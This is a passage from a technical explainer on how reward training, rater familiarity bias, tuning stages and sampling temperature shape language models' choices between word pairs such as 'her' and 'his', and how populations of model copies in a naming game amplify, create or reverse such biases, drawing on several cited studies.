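In reward training, a developer scores the model's answers, often with a second model that predicts people's ratings. Training raises the average score but charges a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tuned and starting probabilities, multiplied by a number β. (This β is unrelated to the regression slope for word counts.)

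Suppose the base model gives "her" a probability of b, and the tuned model gives it p. With rewards R_her and R_his, training looks for the p that maximises

p R_her + (1 − p) R_his − β [ p log(p / b) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − b)) ]

The first two terms are the average reward, and the bracket is the divergence. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to p is zero:

R_her − R_his − β [ log(p / (1 − p)) − log(b / (1 − b)) ] = 0

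The two logarithms are the tuned and base log-odds, so

tuned log-odds = base log-odds + (R_her − R_his) / β

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give the general result for any number of answers:

tuned probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

If the base model is even between the two words, the reward gap is 0.1 and β is 0.05, the tuned log-odds are 2 and the favoured word has a probability of 88%. The result depends heavily on β:

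| β | Tuned probability of the favoured word, even base and reward gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 88% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value. At that setting, a gap of 0.1 makes one answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Even a gap of 0.002 would produce the 88% preference. A model that predicts ratings rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so a strong preference for "his" could come from a difference that no human rater would notice.

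A reward gap can also reverse a preference, which temperature cannot do for two single-token words. If the base model gives "her" a 70% probability and "his" 30%, and the reward for "his" is 0.1 higher, the words become equally likely at β ≈ 0.118. At β = 0.05, "her" falls to 24%. GX-Chen and colleagues tested such a reversal in a small simulation with two groups of good answers, where the group with the lower reward was more likely at the start. The formula predicted that the other group would become more likely at β ≈ 0.132, and the change occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

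If both words earn the same reward, the last term of the formula is zero and the log-odds stay at their base value for every β. This normally happens when a program gives 1 point for any correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In theory, such training removes wrong answers but keeps any preference the model already had between right ones.

### When raters reward familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters tend to favour familiar text, which people find easier to process. They write the reward for an answer as

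reward = true quality + α × log(base probability)

plus a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and therefore cancels. Here α measures how much raters reward familiarity, and the base model's probability stands in for familiarity itself. For two words of equal quality, the reward gap is α times the base log-odds. Substituting this into the earlier formula gives

tuned log-odds = γ × base log-odds, where γ = 1 + α / β

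A base preference of 55% has log-odds of 0.20. Multiplying that by γ = 5 gives 1.0, or a preference of 73%. Familiarity can therefore strengthen a preference, but it never changes which word is the favourite. It also cannot create a preference if the base is exactly even, because γ times zero is zero.

To measure α, *Verbalized Sampling* used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of answers with human ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. The study tested whether the answer with the higher average log-probability per token also had the higher helpfulness rating. It estimated α as 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When the difference in log-probability increased by one standard deviation, the odds of a higher rating rose by 42% to 47%.

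Answers matched for correctness can still differ in quality. A clearly written answer may be both more predictable and more helpful, so part of α may reflect a reasonable judgement by the raters.

A larger difficulty in applying the number to a word pair is that the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the study measured the average per token. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. At β = 0.05, γ would then be about 1.1, whereas using 0.57 directly gives 12.4. Neither figure comes from measurements of one-word answers. The data support a familiarity effect much more strongly than they support any particular value of γ for {her, his}.

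### One equation for data, tuning and decoding

Dividing by the temperature T, as for any log-odds, gives

observed log-odds = (γ × base log-odds + reward gap / β) / T

The reward gap now means the part that familiarity does not explain. The training data acts through the base log-odds, ratings act through γ and the reward gap, and decoding acts through T. Very different models can therefore produce the same observed preference:

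| Base preference | γ | Reward gap / β | T | Observed preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 88% |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 88% |
| 60% | 4.9 | 0 | 1 | 88% |
| 73% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 88% |

Knowing only that a model writes "her" 88% of the time is not enough to tell these cases apart. Setting T to 1 and measuring the base model removes two of the unknowns. The remaining change could still come from familiarity or from a reward gap. If the base model was exactly even, the change must come from a reward gap, because familiarity can only multiply a preference that already exists.

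Comparing many word pairs can help distinguish sharpened preferences from new ones. A researcher can plot each pair's tuned log-odds against its base log-odds, with both models at T = 1. If tuning only sharpens preferences, the points lie on a line through zero with slope γ. Reward gaps that differ from pair to pair scatter the points around the line and reverse the sign of the log-odds for some pairs. Errors in the base measurements make the slope look too small, so a slope close to 1 does not exclude some sharpening. Ansari's number choices would not fit a single line, because most of the favourites changed.

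The equation also explains why temperature may have little visible effect on a tuned model. Log-odds of 0.4 give a preference of 60% at T = 1 and 66% at T = 0.6. Log-odds of 5 give 99.3% and 99.98%, a difference that few experiments would detect. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) reports a similar contrast in answers to science and maths questions. When the temperature was raised from 0.6 to 1 and top-p truncation was removed, the accuracy of the Llama 3 70B base model fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the tuned version's accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%.

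In extreme cases, no practical temperature can restore an even choice. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts that called for an even choice among the options. Tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, and for some prompts the logit gap exceeded 14. At T = 1, a gap of 14 means odds of about 1.2 million to one. At T = 2, the odds are still about 1,100 to one, and reducing them to 60–40 would take a temperature of about 35.

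### Where the equation fails

The formula describes the best possible outcome of reward training, but real training may not reach it. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2. A correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Since the rewards were equal, the formula predicts that the ratio between the two numbers will not change. But across repeated runs at several values of β, all but one of the ordinary ones ended with a single answer. In most of those, the answer was 1, which the base model had already favoured.

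The steps of the training process suggest a reason. In a simple version of reward training, an answer's logit rises in proportion to how often the model gives that answer and how far its reward exceeds the current average. For two answers with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and the same reward R,

change in logit gap ∝ (p₁ − p₂) × (R − average reward)

Early in training, many outputs have the wrong format, so the average reward is below R. The more common answer then gains more than its rival, so its lead grows. The penalty pulls the ratio back towards the base model's, but only weakly when β is small. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure towards one answer to maximising average reward, and treats the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful adjustment.

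GX-Chen and colleagues then gave the less likely of two good answers a bonus reward equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities in the base model. In the formula, this bonus makes them equally likely. For a 55–45 base preference and β = 0.05, the bonus is only 0.01. With it, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often, so a developer can prevent much of the narrowing by adjusting the rewards.

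The strength of the preference also depends on the form of the penalty. Some training methods measure the divergence in the other direction, from the base model to the tuned one, which changes the formula. With this penalty, if the base model gives both words equal probability, the reward gap is 0.1 and β = 0.05, the favoured word gets 81% instead of 88%.

The equation does not cover instruction tuning, which has no reward and no β. When preference alignment follows instruction tuning, the penalty normally measures distance from the instruction-tuned model, so the "base log-odds" in the formula should come from that model. If they came from the original base model, changes caused by the example answers would be counted as effects of the ratings.

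Raters probably never compared "her" with "his" as answers to a prompt like the naming game's. They rated whole replies to other requests, and those ratings affected this choice because the model uses the same weights for both. A reward gap inferred from the tuned model's log-odds therefore summarizes the effect of training and may not correspond to any actual pair of scores.

### Finding the stage responsible

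If a developer has published checkpoints, the versions saved between stages, reading the log-odds of a word pair at each one, with the same prompt and T = 1, divides the total change among the stages. With invented numbers:

| Checkpoint | Probability of "her" | Log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52% | 0.08 | – |
| After instruction tuning | 60% | 0.41 | +0.33 |
| After preference alignment | 85% | 1.73 | +1.33 |
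| Finished model | 86% | 1.82 | +0.08 |

Here preference alignment contributed most of the change, so the next step would be to count "her" and "his" in the answers that raters chose and rejected. If instruction tuning had contributed most, the next step would be to check the example answers. OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 have public checkpoints for these stages.

Most published results for individual tuning stages concern how varied a model's output is. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor, which is roughly how many equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among at each step. In story writing, instruction tuning reduced it by 42.3% in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, with a reduction of 25.6% compared with 14.9% for instruction tuning.

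In a separate set of public checkpoints, instruction tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. DPO and PPO, another common method of reward training, each lowered it further, to 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected new ratings on the model's latest answers preserved more variety. Yang and colleagues suggest that fresh answers expose the model to options that a fixed set of ratings leaves out.

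Other studies also disagree about which tuning stage reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that in Liu's work instruction tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it, although Liu's Tulu 3 results showed little loss at any stage. *Verbalized Sampling* found a large loss in the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, where a score for differences in meaning fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after DPO. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites work by Karouzos and colleagues in which the stage with the largest loss varied between model families, and adds that some models produce more variety than their target data. It is therefore unsafe to assume that preference alignment caused a bias just because it came last.

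Samanta and colleagues found that instruction tuning had the decisive effect on choices from a short list in both OLMo 2 and Tulu 3. They took the base distribution closest to the instruction-tuned model and tracked the answers that made up its top 90% of probability. By the end of tuning, those answers' share of probability was about 1.43 times its base level in OLMo 2 and 1.28 times in Tulu 3.

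None of these studies tracked a word pair. A model can become more certain at one stage and change which word it prefers at another.

### Whether tuning adds a preference or selects one

Yang and colleagues tested whether a base model already contains the narrow behaviour of a tuned one. They had the base Llama 3 70B write most of each reply. Whenever the base model's most likely next token had a low probability, the much smaller tuned Llama 3 8B supplied one word instead. Most of these interventions came near the beginning of the reply, and the base model's branching factor then fell quickly. A short prefix in the tuned model's style was enough to narrow the base model's output without any change to its weights.

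They conclude that tuning may mainly steer a model towards openings such as "Sure", after which the base model's output was already predictable. Suppose a base model opens with "Sure" 10% of the time and then writes "her" 90% of the time. After all other openings it writes "her" 45.6% of the time, so overall it chooses each word of the pair about half the time. If tuning raises the share of "Sure" to 95% and changes nothing else, "her" rises to 88%, although no example or rating favoured the word.

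The experiment has some weaknesses as evidence for this account. The branching factor usually falls as a text gets longer, with or without tuning, so the fairest comparison would be with a prefix of the same length that the base model wrote itself. Length alone is not enough to lower the branching factor, though, since it rose when Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens. The tuned helper also supplied words exactly where the base model was uncertain, and those words may have carried content as well as style.

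The direct test for {her, his} is to give the base model the opening that the tuned model normally writes and measure the log-odds again. If the base model then matches the tuned one across many pairs, tuning probably selected an existing preference. If the base model still gives the two words about equal probability while the tuned model strongly favours "her" after the same opening, tuning changed the word choice itself. The "Elias" stories suggest that this second kind of change also happens. Flint and colleagues fixed the answer template in the naming game, so a different opening cannot explain the preference they measured, though tuning could still have changed how the models interpret the prompt.

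When a company has not published the base model, a researcher might instead ask the tuned model to list possible answers with their probabilities, the method that gives *Verbalized Sampling* its name. When GPT-4.1 was asked to name a US state, its stated probabilities had a divergence of 0.139 from the states' frequencies in a large web corpus, compared with 0.542 for its direct answers. The same method brought simulated dice rolls close to the even spread a die should produce. A model that lists "her" and "his" at 50% each may therefore be describing a fair choice, so its answer would not establish that the base model was neutral.

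## Following the choice through repeated interaction

Individual bias describes only a copy's first choice in the naming game. From the second meeting on, a copy's prompt includes a record of earlier rounds, and its response to that record may be largely unrelated to its first preference. Explaining why a population settles on "her" therefore requires the model's policy, the table of its choice probabilities for every possible recent history of play.

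### Extracting a policy

One round can leave four different entries in a copy's record, because the copy picked one of two words and so did its partner. Two rounds can leave 16, and so on. With a memory of up to five rounds, the number of possible records is

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

where the 1 is the empty record. The points do not add to this number, because they follow from the words.

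Flint and colleagues turned each record into a prompt, read the probabilities of the two words and stored them. To simulate a meeting, a program looks up the records of two copies, draws a word for each from the stored probabilities and adds the result to both records. If a record already has five rounds, the program drops the oldest. The language model does not run during the game, so a simulation can include many thousands of copies.

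The experiment covered four tuned models and eleven word pairs that earlier research had linked to social bias: {her, his}, {he, she}, {man, woman}, {husband, wife}, {straight, gay}, {Black, White}, {White, African}, {American, Mexican}, {old, young}, {short, tall} and {less, more}. In the main comparison, populations of 24 copies played each game 1,000 times. A run counted as agreement once at least 98% of the last 72 meetings were matches.

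The earlier check of Phi-4 compared stored and sampled answers one record at a time. Flint and colleagues also compared whole games played by live models with those run from stored policies, in three cases: Phi with {her, his}, Phi with {husband, wife} and Llama with {straight, gay}. At each group size they ran 50 live games with Phi or 20 with Llama, and the results were close to those from the stored policies. Near an even split, though, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points for 50 games and 22 for 20 games, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. They did not run this comparison for Qwen or GPT populations.

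Qwen, Phi and Llama ran in compressed 4-bit versions, and the full versions might have somewhat different policies. Compression can change a model's preferences, as it did for the faulty copy of Llama 2 in the phrase-order study.

### Amplified, induced and reversed preferences

A population can strengthen its members' preference, develop one that they lacked or settle on the word they disfavoured. Flint and colleagues found all three results in both GPT and Llama populations of 24 copies:

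| Word pair | Single copies, empty record | Word that populations favoured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| {American, Mexican} | favour "Mexican" | "Mexican", more strongly | amplification |
| {White, African} | neutral | "African" | induction |
| {straight, gay} | favour "straight" | "gay" | reversal |

In the simple mathematical game used for comparison, a copy that knows both words picks one of them with a constant probability, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Repeated play strengthens this fixed preference but cannot create or reverse it.

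GPT and Qwen were both close to neutral on their first choices, yet GPT populations developed only mild collective biases, while Qwen's ranged from weak to strong. Llama populations almost always ended on the same word of a pair. Phi's results came closest to the fixed-lean prediction but were still far from it for five of the eleven pairs.

Differences in initial preferences also cannot explain the {her, his} split in the opening case, because single copies of all four models started with nearly the same preference.

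These patterns also appeared when the reward and penalty were the same size, and with other memory lengths. In a version where copies exchanged short justifications along with their words, neutral copies still produced a collective bias that grew with population size. More testing is needed to determine whether reversal also occurs in that version.

### A game with one round of memory

A simplified game shows how a population can move away from its members' first preference. Each copy remembers only its last round. After a match, it repeats its word. After a mismatch, it picks word A with probability m, regardless of the word it used before.

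If a share x of a large population picks A, a random pair matches on A with probability x² and mismatches with probability 2x(1 − x). A's share in the next round is therefore

x² + 2m·x(1 − x)

If 55% of the copies pick A at first but only 20% pick it after a mismatch, the next share picking A is about 40% (0.3025 from pairs that matched on A, plus 0.099 from mismatched pairs). The share then falls to 26% and 14%, and the population ends up agreeing on B, although most copies began with A.

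Subtracting x from the next share gives the change in one round:

change = (2m − 1)·x(1 − x)

As long as both words are in use, x(1 − x) is positive, so whether A's share rises or falls depends only on m. If m is below 0.5, A's share falls from any starting point, even 99%. In a large population, the first preference affects how long agreement takes but not which word the population settles on. Two models with identical first choices will therefore settle on different words if one has an m of 0.45 and the other an m of 0.55.

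### Where a real policy becomes uneven

Real copies do take their previous word into account. In Ashery and colleagues' game with the letters Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 usually switched letters after a mismatch. Two mismatched copies therefore tended to swap letters, which left the total for each letter almost unchanged.

After one mismatch, copies switched from Q to M slightly less often than from M to Q. A copy that had picked Q chose M 95.1% of the time, and a copy that had picked M chose it again 0.5% of the time. The two rates average 47.8%, so the one-round formula predicts a win for Q. But M won all 40 runs, so the deciding difference must come from longer records.

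It shows up in the third meeting. The table pairs each record with its mirror image, in which Q and M trade places. The copy's own letter comes first in each round:

| Record | Picks M | Mirror-image record | Picks Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| M–Q, then Q–M | 84.8% | Q–M, then M–Q | 45.1% |
| Q–Q, then Q–M | 93.6% | M–M, then M–Q | 84.1% |
| Q–M, then M–M | 100.0% | M–Q, then Q–Q | 99.6% |
| M–M, then M–M | 99.9% | Q–Q, then Q–Q | 98.9% |

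If the model treated the letters alike, the two percentages in each row would be equal. They are nearly equal after a match, but after a mismatch a copy is more likely to switch to M than to Q. M then becomes slightly more common, so copies match on it more often, and those matches lead them to repeat it.

If a policy treats the two words evenly in every pair of mirror-image records, neither word has an advantage and chance picks the winner. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of one model this way. In its experiment, 24 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 chose among three random five-letter strings, and different runs ended on different strings. This rules out a string that always wins, but not a moderate bias. The prompt also mentioned no reward, and only the listener in each meeting updated its memory. Arbitrary labels do not guarantee an even policy,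 since the letters Q and M have no relevant meaning in the game either.

### Why larger groups are more predictable

In a small group, luck in the first few meetings can outweigh an uneven policy. For the one-round game, the effect has an exact formula. If N copies each pick A at first with probability p, the probability that the group ends on A is

P(A wins) = [1 − (1 − p + pθ)ᴺ] / (1 − θᴺ), where θ = ((1 − m) / m)²

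The formula works because the average value of θ^k, where k is the number of copies picking A, stays the same from one meeting to the next. When m is 0.5, θ is 1, the fraction is undefined, and the probability is p. The collective bias equals the individual bias at every group size only in that case.

The table compares two invented cases with the results that Flint and colleagues obtained for GPT and the pair {White, African}:

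| Copies | GPT, runs ending on "African" | One-round game, p = 0.50 and m = 0.51 | One-round game, p = 0.55 and m = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 52% | 45% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 59% | 19% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 98% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

In the third column, the copies have no initial preference and lean towards A by one percentage point after a mismatch. That is enough for A to win 98% of the time in a group of 100. The average pull towards A is the same at any group size, but random fluctuations in A's share shrink as the group grows. In the last column, a single copy favours A, but the group increasingly favours B.

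Llama showed a similar change with {straight, gay}. Single copies preferred "straight", and the preference switched to "gay" only in groups of at least six.

The group size at which the outcome becomes certain varies widely. Two copies were enough for Llama with {short, tall}, while Qwen with {Black, White} needed about 10,000. In smaller groups, a run can still end on the weak word, but as the group grows, such runs become rarer and take longer than runs that end on the strong word.

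A weak collective bias in a small group is therefore hard to interpret. Twenty games with three GPT copies would produce about 12 wins for "African", but 12 heads in twenty flips of a fair coin is also common. In groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the letter M's 26 wins out of 40 could be due to chance, or they could be a sign of a bias that would be overwhelming in a larger group. Repeating the game with more copies would help show which is the case.

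### Stable and unstable agreement

For very large populations, one can calculate the outcome without simulating individual meetings. Let x_k be the share of copies that have record k. Flint and colleagues describe how it changes with a mean-field equation, which replaces random meetings with their average effect:

dx_k / dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j)

The product xᵢxⱼ is the probability that a copy with record i meets one with record j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that this meeting leaves the first copy with record k. The double sum is therefore the total probability that a copy has record k after a meeting. The term −x_k subtracts the share of copies that had record k before the meeting, so copies that keep record k cancel out.

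The values of P_k come directly from the policy. A copy with record i picks "her" with probability q(i). When copies with records i and j interact, both pick "her" with probability q(i)q(j), and their records gain a match on that word. The first picks "her" and the second picks "his" with probability q(i)(1 − q(j)), and the other two cases follow in the same way. There are 1,365 possible records, so there are 1,365 linked equations.

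Once every record contains only "her", these shares stop changing. This complete agreement is stable if the population returns to it after a few copies deviate, and unstable if the deviation grows. In the one-round game with m = 0.2, agreement on B is stable because a small group of copies picking A shrinks to 40% of its size each round. Agreement on A is unstable because a small group picking B grows by 60% each round.

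In the full game, Flint and colleagues found two common situations. For some combinations of model and word pair, only agreement on the strong word is stable, so a large population can settle only on that word. For others, agreement on either word is stable. A longer memory makes this possible, because a copy that has recorded four matches on "her" can ignore one partner who says "his". Which word the population settles on then depends on the early rounds.

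The pair {her, his} appears to be of this kind in all four models. In the October 2025 preprint of the study, Flint and colleagues list the largest eigenvalue for each agreement, a number that is negative if small deviations die out and positive if they grow:

| Model | Strong word | Eigenvalue, agreement on "her" | Eigenvalue, agreement on "his" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | her | −0.543 | −0.101 |
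| Phi | her | −0.933 | −0.553 |
| GPT | his | −0.766 | −0.615 |
| Llama | his | −0.234 | −0.202 |

All eight values are negative, so each model could in principle keep agreeing on either word. The published paper revised the stability results for at least one other pair, so the exact values may have changed too.

A more negative eigenvalue means a faster return to an agreement after a small disturbance, but it does not determine which word wins. In GPT and Llama, agreement on "her" has the more negative eigenvalue, yet "his" wins. The outcome depends on which agreement's basin of attraction the population starts in, meaning the set of starting points from which it moves towards that agreement. As a simplified example, suppose one model's population moves to "her" whenever more than 45% of its copies pick that word, while another's does so only above 55%. If both start at 50%, the first settles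 on "her" and the second on "his". The real boundary divides combinations of 1,365 shares instead of a single percentage, but a small shift in it could separate the four models in the same way.

#### How lopsided the basins are

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, measured how difficult it is to push a population out of an agreement. They planted copies that always gave the rival word, as in the earlier test with Q and M, but used the stored policies and populations of 10,000. The table shows the share of planted copies needed to switch the population in at least half the runs, as a median over the word pairs:

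| Model | To overturn the strong word | To overturn the weak word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT | 16.6% | 10.2% |
| Qwen | 43.5% | 23.0% |
| Phi | 28.8% | 26.2% |

Llama is by far the most lopsided, which fits the near-certain outcomes in its populations of 24. A handful of planted copies among 10,000 was often enough to overturn its weak word. When Ashery and colleagues started Llama 3.1 groups in complete agreement on Q, the groups moved to M even without planted copies.

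#### Populations that never settle

Large Llama populations do not agree on one word from {less, more} or {old, young}. For {less, more}, Flint and colleagues found that agreement on either word is unstable. Whenever one word nearly takes over, the policy pushes the population back towards a mixture. For {old, young}, agreement on one word is unstable and agreement on the other is marginal, meaning small deviations neither clearly grow nor clearly die out.

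Small populations can still agree on these pairs, because chance can lead them to a single word. Larger populations are less likely to agree, whereas for the other pairs the outcome becomes more certain as the population grows. Qwen has a milder version of the problem with {husband, wife}. Agreement on its weak word is marginal, so a few small populations drifted towards that word without settling, while large ones reliably agreed on the strong word.

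### Changing who meets whom

In all the games above, any copy could meet any other. Passaro and colleagues also placed the policies on three kinds of sparse network, in which copies meet only their neighbours, and compared these with the fully mixed game in populations of 1,000 to 100,000 copies. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs under all conditions. The 42 exclude the two Llama pairs that do not settle.

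Both exceptions were GPT pairs. When all copies could meet, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 copies and in every run with more. When each copy had four neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 copies, 95% with 10,000 and 100% with 100,000. For {tall, short}, "tall" won at least 99.5% of runs when all copies could meet, but "short" won at least 94.5% when each copy had four neighbours. Chance in small groups cannot explain these reversals, because they became stronger as the population grew.

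The policies were identical in both settings, so the cause must be the pattern of meetings. Copies that keep meeting the same neighbours develop correlated records, whereas the mean-field equation assumes that two partners' records are independent. If the program reshuffles the neighbours before every meeting and each copy has the same number of them, the equation is the same as for the fully mixed game. Fixed neighbours therefore seem necessary for the reversals that occur when each copy has four neighbours.

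Fixed neighbours were also necessary for agreement on one of the Llama pairs, {young, old}. Fully mixed populations of 1,000 or more copies never agreed, but populations with four fixed neighbours per copy always did. Agreement disappeared again when the researchers reshuffled the neighbours. The pair {more, less} remained unsettled except in 10% of runs with 1,000 copies and four neighbours each.

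Sparse networks usually slow agreement as well. Qwen populations with four neighbours per copy took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as fully mixed ones, depending on the word pair. A short experiment on a sparse network could therefore end before a collective bias becomes visible.

Llama's agreement on "her" was also more fragile on the sparse networks. A population that began with "her" in every record left that agreement without any planted copies, which did not happen in the fully mixed game. The favoured word is still "his", as it already was for Llama populations, but a second agreement that is stable in one setting may not survive in another.

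These network results come from stored policies. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) used live models on networks, but with only 16 copies, each connected to three others. The reversals in GPT grew with population size, so such a small group would be a weak test of them.

#### Populations of more than one model

When different models interact, the outcome also depends on how strongly each one follows the majority in its memory. Minegishi's group filled each copy's memory with a label assigned to its model, then let different models from the same family interact. In all seven families, the most capable model's label won most often. With 12 copies of a larger Claude model and 12 of a smaller one, the larger model's label won in 81% of runs.

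To explain this, Minegishi and colleagues compare how often a label appears in a copy's memory with how often the copy uses it. If 60% of the memory is one label, a copy that reflects its memory uses that label 60% of the time, while a copy that amplifies the majority uses it more often and so sends the other models a more consistent label. In the three families with public weights, the estimated strength of this amplification increased with model size. In a mixed population, the winning word may therefore reflect which model sticks more consistently to the majority label in its memory, even if no model prefers that word.

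### Tracing the policy back to training

The reversals show that a model's first preference does not always explain which word a population settles on. If the training data or tuning makes single copies of Llama prefer "straight", that preference alone cannot explain why their populations settle on "gay". Similarly, a count of "her" and "his" cannot explain why four models with similar first choices divide into two groups, unless the count also affects how the models respond to a record of play.

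Whatever shapes a model's first choice might also shape its later ones, since the same weights produce them all. For example, word frequency could matter more when the record of earlier rounds is confusing than when it is empty. Tuning could change how readily a model abandons a word after a mismatch. West and Potts found that tuning changed how models responded to earlier rounds of rock-paper-scissors.

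Flint and colleagues tested no base models, so their results cannot show how much of the policy comes from pretraining and how much from tuning. Ashery and colleagues found a tilt in one untuned model, so tuning is not necessary for such a tilt. With an empty record, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B chose one of two random strings 50.6% of the time. After one round, it chose that string 63.0% of the time on average over the four possible records.

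This does not yet show that the base model would produce the same winner. The test covered one pair of strings and the first three meetings, and no group of base models played the game. After a match on the weaker string, the base model repeated it only 46.6% of the time, whereas the tuned model nearly always repeated a successful letter. Tuning may therefore be largely responsible for the habit of repeating a successful choice, which lets a group agree, even if some of the preference for one word comes from pretraining.

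To investigate this for {her, his}, a researcher could extract the policies of the base and tuned versions of the same model. With both orders of presentation, the 1,365 records require 2,730 prompts per version, or somewhat more if a word has several spellings. Simulated games can then show which parts of the policy matter:

1. Set the probability of "her" for the empty record to 50% and leave the rest of the tuned policy unchanged. If a large population still settles on the same word, the first preference is not needed to explain the result.
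2. Make the responses to mismatches even. For each record that ends in a mismatch, average the log-odds of "her" with the log-odds of "his" in the mirror-image record, and use the result for both. If the collective bias disappears, it depends on those responses.
3. Replace the tuned model's word preference in each pair of mirror-image records with the base model's, while keeping the tuned model's tendency to repeat or switch. If the winner stays the same, the base model's preferences are sufficient to produce it once the copies can coordinate.

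The last step requires separating the preference for the word itself from the response to the history. Let L be the log-odds of "her" after a given record, and L* the log-odds of "her" after its mirror image. The half-sum, (L + L*) / 2, is the preference for the word, and the half-difference, (L − L*) / 2, is the response to the history. The hybrid policy adds the base model's half-sum to the tuned model's half-difference. A model's half-sum can be zero for the empty record and large for records that end in a mismatch, so a preference can be absent from the model's first answer and still determine the game's outcome.

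## How temperature acts when choices feed back

Temperature cannot change which of two one-token words a model favours in a single choice. In the naming game, it strengthens or weakens the policy's preference at each of the 1,365 records, but for a given order of presentation each record keeps its favoured word. A population's path depends on an average over many records, and that average can cross 50% even if no single entry does. Temperature can therefore affect how quickly a population agrees, whether the agreement lasts and, in principle, which word wins.

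### One policy at three temperatures

Suppose each copy in a large population sees three words from the last round, drawn at random, and then picks A or B. At T = 1, the log-odds of A are −6 if the copy has seen no A, −2 if it has seen one, 2.2 if it has seen two and 2.4 if it has seen three. The table gives the probability of picking A, and the results for a population that starts evenly split:

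| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen no A | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| Seen one A | 1.8% | 11.9% | 26.9% |
| Seen two A | 98.8% | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| Seen three A | 99.2% | 91.7% | 76.9% |
| Share of A after one round | 50.1% | 49.7% | 48.4% |
| Final share of A | 99% | 0.4% | 26% |

A copy is always more likely to follow the majority it has seen, yet the copies settle on A at T = 0.5 and on B at T = 1. At 0.5, copies almost always follow a unanimous record, so A's slight advantage in the mixed records decides the outcome. At 1, copies that have seen only A still pick B 8% of the time, while copies that have seen only B hardly ever pick A. At 2, copies follow the majority too weakly to settle on either word.

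The reversal requires a policy with several different entries. In the earlier game with one round of memory, a single probability determined the winner, and temperature could not move that probability across 50%.

Very low temperatures also give more weight to the first choice. If single copies pick a word 70% of the time at T = 0.5, they pick it 99.98% of the time at T = 0.05. All 24 copies in a group then start with that word in 99.5% of games, and they keep it if a record of matches on a word makes it the most likely next choice.

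Single copies of Llama preferred "straight" in the pair {straight, gay}, but populations of 24 copies settled on "gay". If single copies prefer "straight" whichever word is listed first, a low enough temperature should make the populations settle on "straight" too.

### Speed and lasting agreement

In the supplement to their preprint, Flint and colleagues show that complete agreement is permanent only if a record containing only one of the two words makes the model certain to repeat it. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly 100% at a positive temperature, so a copy can always deviate, and temperature affects how often this happens. If the logit gap is 8, a copy picks the rival word about 0.00001% of the time at T = 0.5, 0.03% at T = 1 and 1.8% at T = 2.

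Their test for agreement requires matches in 98% of recent meetings. If copies deviate independently with probability e, two copies mismatch with probability 2e(1 − e), which reaches 2% when e is about 1%. At T = 2, the population in this example would therefore usually fail the test, even if the deviations did not affect later choices.

A simplified model by Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, shows how temperature affects speed. Each agent has a probability for each word and says one word, and the listener moves its own probabilities a fraction α of the way towards that word. Near an even split, a small lead δ changes at the rate

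α × (1/T − 1) × δ

The more common word's lead grows when the temperature T is below 1 and shrinks when T is above 1. For example, an agent that gives a word a 55% probability says it 60% of the time at T = 0.5 and 52.5% of the time at T = 2. At T = 1, only chance moves the lead. The boundary is at 1 only if agents otherwise repeat words in the proportions they have learned. Agents that exaggerate the majority in their record could still reach agreement above T = 1.

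### Evidence from the two-word game

Flint and colleagues fixed the temperature at 0.5 to imitate deployed models, and say their findings are robust to changes in it. Their preprint shows no data for this claim. In the published paper, they cite a supplementary figure and describe the dynamics as qualitatively equivalent, but the main text does not give the temperatures tested or the winners at each one.

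Amplification, induction and reversal could all still occur at another temperature, even if the winning word changed for some pairs. However, reversal cannot occur at arbitrarily low temperatures if single copies of the model prefer the same word in both orders and repeat it after matches.

### Eleven temperatures in a game with 10,000 words

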